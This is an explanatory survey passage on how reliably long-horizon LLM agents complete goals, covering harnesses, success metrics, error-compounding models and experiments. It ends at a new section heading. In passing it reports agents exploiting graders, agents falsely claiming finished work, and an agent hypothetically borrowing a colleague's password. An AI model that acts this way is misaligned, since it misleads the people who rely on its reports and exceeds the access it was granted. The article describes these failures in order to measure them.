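# Reliability and goal completion in long-horizon autonomous LLM agents

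## What a long-horizon agent is and what counts as success

A long-horizon agent is a language model that uses software tools to work through many steps towards a goal, with little human help, on a task that would take a person hours or days. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text and produces text. With tools it can also edit files, run programs, fill in web forms or place orders with suppliers. Companies now hand such agents whole pieces of work. It is hard to judge from a single success rate how far companies can depend on the results, because people who measure agents define "long task" and "success" differently.

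### From language model to agent

A model on its own answers one prompt and stops. It keeps no memory between calls, and it can write a request to use a tool but needs the software around it to carry the request out, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains. Many developers call this software the harness. Others call it the scaffold, and some use "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions and "harness" for the part that runs the model. In the broad sense, the harness is everything in an agent except the model, hence the common shorthand "agent = model + harness".

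The model and harness work in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call, and control goes back to the user. A step is one action and its result, and a run is everything from the user's request to the stop. Nothing in the basic loop checks whether the final message is true.

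Each step makes the prompt longer, and a model can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. This limit is the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* compares to a working memory, separate from the text the model was trained on. Developers measure it in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so the larger window holds roughly 2,500 pages. An agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can still fill it. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces the history with a shorter version and the run continues, but this loses details. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, acknowledges that a summary can leave out why an earlier fix failed, and describes a newer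 method in which the model keeps notes and can search its earlier context windows.

According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the agent stores its state, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reduces all of this to one job, giving the model the context it needs at every step and nothing irrelevant or misleading. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, reports a recurring finding that the same model completes longer tasks in a better harness. Any success rate therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

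Suppose a company tells an agent to move its billing code to a new payments library, a ready-made package of code for charging cards, and to keep every test passing. The tests are small programs that check that the billing code works correctly. The agent searches the code for every place that calls the old library, writes a plan, changes the files one after another, runs the tests, reads the failures and repairs what it broke. After about 40 steps, it reports that the move is complete. If it wrongly concludes at step 6 that both libraries use cents, when the new one uses whole euros, each later change can build on that mistake. The agent may not run into the resulting errors until step 35, if at all.

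### Three meanings of "long"

The first measure of a task's length is the time a person would need to complete it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses this measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most of its tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and times them. An agent's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR estimates that the agent succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. It does not measure how long an agent can keep running, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also requires a task to be one coherent unit. It counts 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could share them out. Debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem, does count as a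 long task.

Other researchers, including Chen and colleagues, define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. They distinguish this from context window size and memory. An agent can complete a long task with a small window if its harness summarises earlier work, and a system with a large window may retain nothing between sessions. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) caution in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty. A long record may therefore reflect repeated failures rather than a harder task. For example, the billing agent might take 90 steps because it broke the same test six times.

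"Long horizon" can also refer to elapsed time. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes an agent that orders parts for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and waits three weeks for delivery. The agent works in short bursts between the waits, and Prakash notes that benchmarks use "long horizon" in a different sense. Waiting can also take up most of a short run. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague where some code was located. It asked the wrong person and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. The run lasted 98 actions and 22 minutes, and the agent never started copying the code, as its task required.

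The same job can have very different lengths depending on the measure. The billing move might take an engineer two days and the agent 40 steps and 50 minutes. The agent's elapsed time could grow to a week if someone in finance has to approve the new payments contract halfway through.

### Completion, partial completion and reliability

Goal completion means that the final result meets the user's request. The agent's own report is poor evidence of this. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A false completion occurs when an agent reports that it has finished work when it has not. In the billing example, the agent might announce success while three files still call the old library.

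Strict tests of completion check only the end state. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which simulates customer service, counts a run as a success only if the final database is identical to the one correct end state and the agent's replies contain the information the customer needed. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the shop's policy by processing a return without first getting the customer's confirmation, and still leave the database in the right state. Wang and colleagues therefore separate bare task completion from completion within the rules, and both from safe termination, where the agent stops or asks for help in a way its instructions allow. A billing agent that finds it has no password for the new library, says so and stops has not reached the goal, but it has done much better than one that borrows a colleague's password.

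Some tests give credit for completing part of a task. Anthropic recommends this for tasks with several components, reasoning that a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to issue the refund is better than one that fails immediately. OpenAI reports a partial-credit score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. This does not mean that the agent finished 72.6% of the tasks. The value of partial work depends on the task. Half of a literature search is useful, but a billing system left halfway through a migration between two libraries may charge some customers twice.

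Reliability is how consistently and predictably an agent succeeds over repeated runs and under changed conditions, and how limited the harm is when it fails, so an agent can complete a task once without being reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measures them with twelve metrics. By this standard, a less capable system can be more reliable than a more capable one if it is used only for work it can do.

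Repeated runs of the same task give the simplest figures:

- **pass@1** is the probability that a single run succeeds.
- **pass@k** is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds.
- **pass^k** (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed.

Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k for work such as customer service, where every customer expects the right answer. If an agent succeeds in $c$ of $n$ runs of a task, they estimate pass^k as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes, and pass@k as $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share that contain at least one. They then average over tasks. With six successes in eight runs, pass@2 is 96% and pass^2 is 54%. A high pass@k is useful mainly when there is a way to identify a successful run, such as a set of tests for code.

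Two agents with the same average success rate can fail in very different ways. Suppose the company in the billing example has ten billing systems, one for each country where it sells, and wants the same move in all of them. One agent always succeeds on eight and always fails on the two that handle refunds in foreign currency. Another has an 80% chance of success on each system in each run, independent of earlier attempts.

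| | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that always fails the same two systems | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Agent that fails at random | 80% | 99% | 51% |

With the first agent, the company can learn which two systems to give to an engineer and leave the other eight to the agent. More runs will not help with those two. With the second, a rerun will probably fix any failure, but someone has to check all ten systems to find the failures.

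Real agents fall between these cases. METR found that on tasks that take a human expert 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use that gives no partial credit, shows the same pattern. Its best performer, Kimi-K3, succeeded in 73.79% of single runs. Over three runs per task, it succeeded at least once on 87.62% of tasks and all three times on 58.82%. Those last two figures would have been about 98% and 40% if it had failed purely at random at the same rate, and both about 74% if it had always failed the same tasks.

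### Who or what judges success

All of these figures depend on a checker, meaning the test, program, model or person that determines whether a result is correct. Anthropic compares the main options. Automatic tests are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A second language model can judge open-ended work such as a report, but its judgements vary between runs and must be calibrated against those of human experts. Expert human judgement is the standard for the other two, but it is slow and expensive.

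Errors in the checker can greatly distort a score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench. An Anthropic researcher then found faults in the test, including a grader that marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the faults were fixed and the model was run with a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Checkers also make mistakes in the agent's favour, and METR has people review suspicious runs for cases where the agent exploited the grader instead of solving the task. METR also found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is judged holistically rather than scored automatically. For the billing move, passing tests are good evidence about whatever the tests cover, but not about whether an engineer could maintain the new code, or whether refunds work if nobody wrote a test for them.

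### General-purpose agents and specialised models

A general-purpose agent does many kinds of work through one model. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, for example, can fill in forms, update customer records, write software, prepare slides and analyse scientific data. A specialised model is a model or system built or trained for one domain, with a fixed range of inputs and outputs. For example, a program that receives the details of a card payment and returns a fraud score cannot move billing code to a new library or delete a database.

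Many systems lie between these ends. A coding agent often combines a general model with a harness for software work. The customer-service agents in *τ-bench* also run on general models, but they can act on the shop's database only through a short list of tools. An organisation can thus narrow what an agent does by changing the harness, without training a new model.

### Kinds of evidence

No single method shows both how often agents reach their goals and why they fail. According to Anthropic's comparison of methods, tests are repeatable but can give false confidence if they do not match real use, while live monitoring captures real use but often lacks a correct answer to grade against. The wider research on long runs also uses several other kinds of evidence.

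| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical models | How small error rates per step add up over a long run | Real steps may not fit the assumptions |
| Controlled experiments | Whether one factor, such as the length of the task, causes failures | The tasks are often simplified |
| Benchmarks and repeated tests | How agents compare on the same tasks, and how consistent each one is | The tasks may differ from real work, and the checker may be wrong |
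| Real work graded by people | Whether an expert would accept the result | Grading is slow and costly, and experts disagree |
| Records and trials of agents in use | What happens with real users, and in a trial what the agent changed | Records often contain no verdict on whether the result was correct |
| Case reports | How a very long run or a serious failure unfolded | One case gives no rate |

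## Mathematical models of how errors add up over a long task

In the simplest model of a long run, every step must be right for the run to succeed. Each step is right with the same probability $p$, and a mistake in one step has no effect on the chance of a mistake in another. A run of $n$ steps then succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

The billing move in the previous section took about 40 steps. An agent that gets 98% of steps right would complete it 45% of the time. At 99% the figure is 67%, and at 99.9% it is 96%. To have a 50% chance of finishing 1,000 steps, an agent needs a per-step success rate $p$ of about 0.9993, or roughly one error in 1,400 steps.

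*Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the best-known use of this formula to Yann LeCun, who argued in 2023 that language models are "doomed" on long outputs because they produce text one token at a time and each token may be wrong. The arithmetic is correct, but each of the formula's assumptions fails to some degree for real agents.

### Why small gains per step matter so much

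Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same assumptions to work out how long a task an agent can finish at a chosen success rate $s$:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Steps the agent gets right | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 34 steps | 11 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
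| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate per step doubles the length of task an agent can finish. Raising per-step accuracy from 98% to 99% has this effect, though the gain looks minor on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can give a false impression that progress is slowing.

The same sensitivity makes forecasts based on step accuracy imprecise. If an agent makes one error in 1,000 observed steps, the estimated task length at which it succeeds half the time is 693 steps. The 95% confidence interval for that length runs from about 125 to about 27,000 steps.

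### The half-life model

Steps are an awkward unit, since two agents may divide the same work differently. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured length in human working time instead, using METR's data. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed that agents have a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of work, given that none has occurred so far. If it is constant, success falls with task length $t$ in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

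$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Here $T_{50}$ is the agent's 50% time horizon, which acts as its half-life. Engineers usually write the same curve as $e^{-\lambda t}$, the standard reliability function, which Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) apply to agents in *Beyond pass@1*. It is also the $p^n$ formula, with task length measured in minutes of human work instead of steps. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

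To find the horizon at another success rate $q$, set $S(t) = q$ and solve for $t$:

$$T_q = T_{50} \times \frac{\ln q}{\ln 0.5}$$

This gives $T_{80} = 0.32 \times T_{50}$ and $T_{99} = 0.0145 \times T_{50}$. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours and a 99% horizon of 14 minutes. Each further "nine" of reliability divides the horizon by ten, so the 99.9% horizon would be about 80 seconds.

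The 50% horizon has to double about six times before the 99% horizon reaches the 50% horizon's original length. Ord estimated that this would take about four years if horizons double every seven months. In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months from newer data, which would reduce the wait to just over two years.

As evidence, Ord showed that this curve fits METR's results about as well as METR's logistic curve, with one parameter fewer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, while a constant hazard predicts 0.32. Ord called the results suggestive and asked for a formal comparison of the fits. People already seemed to be an exception to the constant-hazard pattern. They succeeded on about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, which implies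 a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours under a constant hazard, but their actual rate was above 20%.

### A hazard that falls with task length

Hamilton (2026) ran a more formal comparison with the Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times, which adds one parameter, $\kappa$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^{\kappa}}$$

When $\kappa = 1$, this is Ord's model. The hazard falls as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is below 1, and rises if it is above 1. Hamilton found that $\kappa$ was below 1 for every AI model tested and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For people, it was about 0.37. Hamilton interprets this to mean that a person who gets through the first few minutes of a task rarely fails later, while agents keep making errors at a higher background rate.

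In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that the hazard rate falls during a task and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis. With a falling hazard, agents succeed more often than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and less often on shorter ones.

The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. The table below applies three curves to an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours. On METR's logistic curve, the odds of failure grow by a constant factor each time task length doubles. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6, which makes that factor about 1.8.

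| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 64-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes | 6% |
| Logistic, slope 0.6 | 3.2 hours | 5 minutes | 23% |
| Weibull, $\kappa = 0.6$ | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds | 20% |

The data don't show which curve is right. In Hamilton's comparison, the Weibull curve fitted better for seven language models and the logistic for seven others. Ord notes that the Weibull fits put the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic figure, a wider gap than in this table. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and METR does not publish a 99% figure. The 14-minute figure is therefore best read as the optimistic end of a wide range. A company that needs 99% success has to measure it directly, which takes about 300 runs on comparable tasks without a failure.

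### How a mix of easy and hard tasks imitates a falling hazard

Hamilton's curves compare tasks of different lengths and do not follow one task from start to finish. They therefore allow another explanation, which Ord had raised in a 2025 footnote.

Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks are easy for the agent, with a half-life of 8 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. Suppose also that the hazard within each task is constant.

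| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 0% | 13% |

The average success rate falls by 29% over the first hour of task length, but by only about 8% per hour between 8 and 16 hours. The decline slows because almost all the long tasks that succeed are from the easy half. The agent's hazard on those tasks is constant, so the slower decline does not show that the agent becomes safer the longer it works.

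Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of constant hazards can produce any Weibull curve with $\kappa$ of 1 or less, and any logistic curve on which the odds of failure at most double when the task doubles in length. METR's average slope is within that limit. When Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard but varied in difficulty, the fitted $\kappa$ was 0.53. Hamilton's $\kappa$ values below 1 are therefore no evidence that the hazard falls within a task, and a rising hazard could produce them too.

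Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes during a task. If it is constant within each task, the chance that two runs both succeed (pass^2) equals the chance that one run succeeds (pass@1) at twice the task length, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. In the example, two runs of a 4-hour task both succeed 25% of the time, the same as one run of an 8-hour task. A lower pass^2 would suggest that the hazard falls as a task goes on, and a higher one that it rises.

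Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no sign of a falling hazard. The results suggested a rising hazard for some of the most capable models, including all five in METR's older data release and three of the five that Zhao could test in the same way in the newer release. That finding is fragile, because it held for none of ten models when Zhao kept only the tasks in the newer release that people had been timed on.

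The test also works only if the first hour of a long task is as hard as a separate one-hour task. Zhao checked this on a synthetic task with two open models, and both made more mistakes on identical opening steps when the task went on longer. Recording whether each run was still correct at fixed checkpoints would help resolve the question, but the benchmark results that Hamilton and Ord used include only the final outcome of each run.

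Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length also affect what a horizon means for a user. Moss estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks drawn at random, because the hard tasks lower the average success rate. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model, which treated tasks with estimated human times separately, gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Much of the variation in difficulty that Moss found may therefore come from poor estimates of how long the tasks take people.

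### Errors that cluster

Errors may also concentrate in a few places. Arbuzov and colleagues divide the tokens in a text into $k$ key tokens, where the model makes a consequential choice, and the rest, where errors are rare:

$$P(\text{success}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k \, (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

For a task of fixed length, applying the formula to an agent's steps makes little difference to the predicted success rate. If a 40-step task has four key decisions, each with a 5% chance of error, and every other step has a 0.1% chance of error, the agent succeeds 79% of the time, as it would if the same total risk were spread evenly. But at 400 steps, the agent succeeds 55% of the time if there are still only four key decisions, and 9% if their number grows in proportion to the task's length.

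The dispute is therefore about how fast key decisions accumulate. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that their number grows more slowly than the length of the text and may reach a ceiling. They base this on a synthesis of other research, mostly on text, and have not fitted their formula to data. The pattern may hold for a report that develops one argument, but a billing move that extends to ten countries probably brings new decisions for each one.

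Errors can also cluster within a run because, as Khanal and colleagues put it, a confused agent tends to stay confused. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong, but its errors come in bunches of four. About 90% of its 40-step runs would be free of errors, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. Estimates of $p$ for use in $p^n$ should therefore be based on the chance of a first error, because an average over all steps also counts the errors that follow it.

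In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) reports that step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and interprets the drop as a rising hazard. But if agents rarely recover from errors, as Mittal also found, accuracy would fall even with a constant hazard, because more runs would already have gone wrong by the last third.

### Repair and retries

An error does not have to end the run. Let $e = 1-p$ be the error rate per step and $r$ the share of errors that the agent both notices and fully repairs. The formula becomes

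$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

With a 1% error rate per step over 40 steps, repairing half the errors raises the success rate from 67% to 82%, and repairing 90% raises it to 96%. An agent that repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors can finish tasks about $1/(1-r)$ times as long at the same success rate, so repairing half doubles the length and repairing 90% increases it tenfold.

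Checking can also introduce errors. If an agent with a per-step error rate of $e$ repairs a share $r$ of its errors but breaks a share $b$ of its correct steps, its error rate becomes $e(1-r) + (1-e)b$. For example, an agent that starts with a 1% error rate, repairs half of its errors and breaks one correct step in 200 still has an error rate of about 1%.

Measured repair rates are low when agents work alone. *SecondChance* (2026) starts agents from 129 points at which a run has already gone wrong. The best model, GPT-6.1-sol, recovered completely in 16% of runs, and in 27% when it received a repair plan. If those rates applied to every error, an agent could finish tasks only about 19% and 37% longer, respectively, than it could with no repair. However, some errors do not lower the final score. In one of the test's environments, 40 of the 84 successful runs never fixed the original error.

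Repair requires both noticing an error and correcting it. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and found that an agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of them, but no response removed the error. Because all of these runs failed, they provide little evidence about how often repair works in general.

Outside checks can do much better. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a system that returns a flagged run to an earlier checkpoint and retries. One repair method raised success from 52% to 73% over 120 runs. It turned 25 failures into successes and broke no correct runs, because the checks never flagged a correct run. Simply rerunning from the checkpoint recovered 16% of failures, so luck accounts for part of the gain.

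Retrying the whole task is the crudest form of repair. If attempts are independent and a checker can recognise success, $K$ attempts succeed with probability $1-(1-p_0)^K$, where $p_0$ is the success rate of one attempt. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) covers the case where the failed attempt stays in the context window and lowers the success rate of later attempts to $p_1$:

$$P(\text{success within } K) = p_0 + (1-p_0)\bigl[1-(1-p_1)^{K-1}\bigr]$$

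When the first attempt has a success rate $p_0$ of 60%, at least one of three independent attempts succeeds 94% of the time. If the first failure lowers the success rate of later attempts to 30%, the chance of at least one success falls to 80%. Restarting with an empty context window avoids this loss, but it does not undo changes the failed attempt made to files or databases.

### Voting on each step

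Voting can correct an error before the next step builds on it. The harness runs the model on the same step several times and accepts an answer once it leads by $k$ votes. Suppose there are only two candidate answers, and each vote is right with probability $p$.

Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead. If it contains $m$ wrong votes, it contains $m+k$ right ones, and its probability is $p^{m+k}(1-p)^m$. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^m(1-p)^{m+k}$. The first is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second, and this ratio is the same for every such pair. The right answer therefore wins with probability

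$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this formula to plan a run of more than a million steps on a puzzle, which their system completed without an error. To get the probability for a whole task, raise the formula to the power of the number of steps. For a million steps with $p = 0.99$:

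| Winning margin $k$ | Chance of a wrong result per step | Success over a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | practically 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | practically 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Reaching a margin of four votes takes only about 4.1 votes per step on average, because most votes agree. The margin needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, and a margin of five would be enough for a 90% chance of completing a billion steps.

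These figures hold only if the votes' errors are independent and $p$ is above 0.5 on every step, so an average of 99% is not enough. If the model is more likely to give the wrong answer than the right one on one step in 100,000, a million-step task contains about ten such steps, and adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win on each of them.

Meyerson and colleagues checked whether separate attempts at the same step tended to fail together. In two passes over 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. In the full run, however, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent, especially when the system tried to salvage badly formatted answers. Discarding overlong and badly formatted answers reduced these shared errors, although one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

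Voting also needs a way to tell whether two answers are the same. This is easy for a puzzle move, but two correct edits to a billing file may differ in every line. And if the new library's documentation is unclear about whether prices are in cents or euros, the votes may all be based on the same misreading.

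## Controlled experiments on why long runs fail

The formulas in the previous section describe how fast success falls as tasks get longer, but not why a model that handles step 1 correctly might fail at the same kind of step 100 steps later. Researchers have proposed several causes. A long run has more steps at which to fail and fills the context window with more text, including the agent's own mistakes. Newer messages compete with the original instruction for the model's attention. The agent also leaves behind files and database entries, some of them wrong. In ordinary use all of these grow together, so experiments are needed to separate their effects.

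### Carrying out a known plan

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. At each step the user names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. The main tests used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, a rough measure of its size). In these tests, the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

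All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed less than half of its 15-step runs without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, it would have completed 86% of them. Larger models stayed accurate for more steps, although the task needs no knowledge that the smaller ones lack.

Accuracy on single steps also fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each addition against the model's own previous total, so one early mistake did not make every later answer wrong. The decline therefore means the models made new mistakes more often.

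### Earlier mistakes in the context

To find out why accuracy fell over long runs, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at step 100. Even after an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which suggests that a longer context itself lowers accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, although the context length stayed the same, an effect they call self-conditioning. Language models are trained to predict how a text is likely to continue, and a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at step 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

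The effect disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. They were then about as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training on rewards for correct results weakens the tendency to continue a pattern. Another possible reason is that the model no longer has access to its reasoning from earlier steps and works out each step afresh. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals gave mixed results.

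Reasoning also let models do far more within one reply. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120.

Keeping a running total is very different from an agent's usual work, so Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures from three more realistic tests. They judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). These figures are rough because an agent that repeats a failed search may be imitating its own history or may have no better search to try.

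An old error can also persist when every later step is correct. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a long series of simple records and number each one. At about step 100, Serval changed the number in the model's latest answer to one that was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number. When each later message included the correct count, all 20 runs returned to it within two steps.

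These results suggest removing mistakes from the history. This is easy and works for a running total, which depends only on the history, but an agent's mistakes also change files and databases. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They took 319 unfinished runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value in a planning grid, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue them.

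With the history unchanged, the new model got 50% of the next few entries right. Adding a truthful note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66%. Pakhomov and colleagues also rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value, while the grid still held the wrong one. Accuracy was then 44%, lower than when the mistake was left visible in the unchanged history.

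They also varied the state of the database in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. The agent saw either a confirmation or an error message after it tried to change a record.

| | Agent sees a confirmation | Agent sees an error message |
|---|---|---|
| The change took effect | 49% of tasks completed | 38% |
| The change did not take effect | 28% | 45% |

Pakhomov and colleagues created these mismatches themselves, so the percentages do not show how often histories mislead agents in practice. But mismatches also arise on their own. Among 1,074 grid runs that an agent had declared finished, 393 contained a wrong value that the agent's tool had confirmed saving.

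### Number of steps or length of context

Mittal tried to separate the effect of the number of steps from that of the amount of text, using nine models, four synthetic tasks and 10,664 runs. In three of the tasks, the model receives a series of operations, such as transfers between accounts or edits to a short string. In the fourth, it acts as an agent and follows a hidden chain of points to a target. Each tool call inspects one point and reveals the next.

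A geometric decline, the $p^n$ curve of the previous section, fitted better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The hidden chain produced the steepest falls. These are the success rates of five of the models:

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
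| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

No model exceeded 33% at 16 steps. Every figure is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 runs for each, so individual figures are imprecise. Some of the declines are too steep for a constant error rate per step. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time at 8 steps, so a constant rate would predict about 75% at 16 steps, but it succeeded only 13% of the time.

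The sixteen-step collapse is a poor guide to current agents. Eight of the nine models came out in 2024, and agents built on newer ones finish software tasks that take far more than 16 tool calls. In 21% of runs across Mittal's tasks, the model produced output that the harness could not read as a valid action, which is as much a formatting problem as a reasoning problem. A wrong edit to a string also ruins everything after it, whereas a coding agent can run the tests and go back. Mittal's projection to real benchmarks is also unreliable, because it gives 42% success on 8-step tasks from an average of 61% per step, but $0.61^8$ is about 2%.

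Mittal's comparison of the effects of step count and context length is more informative. Models received the same operations in three ways: one per message with the full history, one per message with a shortened history, and all in a single message. As the number of operations grew, success declined at about the same rate with the single message as with the full history, though it started lower with the single message. Spreading the work over many messages therefore does not cause the decline. With the shortened history, the decline was significantly steeper. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, causes the decline.

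That conclusion goes too far, because shortening the history also removes information. Sinha and colleagues found the opposite in their task, where models lasted longer when they could see only the most recent steps. In that task, a model needs only the latest total from the past, so a short window hides old errors without removing anything the model needs. Mittal's models may have lost earlier work that they still needed, in which case both results would be correct.

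Serval's record-keeping task shows more directly that the context's total length can matter less than its content. Qwen3-8B made no counting errors in 8,000 undisturbed steps. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, although the prompt at step 100 was only about 14% longer. Even a list of the record codes seen so far, which the model could use to spot duplicates, caused counting errors. These typically appeared by step 18, when the prompt was much shorter than those the model had handled without error in undisturbed runs.

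In a shorter version with the irrelevant text, 15 of 20 runs had counting errors. No runs had errors when an exact reminder of the count came just before each record, but 19 of 20 did when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. The experimenter, who knew the right answer, supplied the reminders. In a real task, the harness would need its own reliable record of the count.

Other abilities did decline as runs went on. In the undisturbed runs, the error rate for recognising repeated records rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second. The model missed more records it had last seen at least 150 steps earlier and more often mistook new records for old ones, but it did not get worse at recognising records from 5 or 40 steps before. A single error rate per step hides these differences. Serval's evidence comes from one small model with reasoning switched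 off, so it shows that such differences can occur, but not how large they are in a frontier agent.

### Drift away from the first instruction

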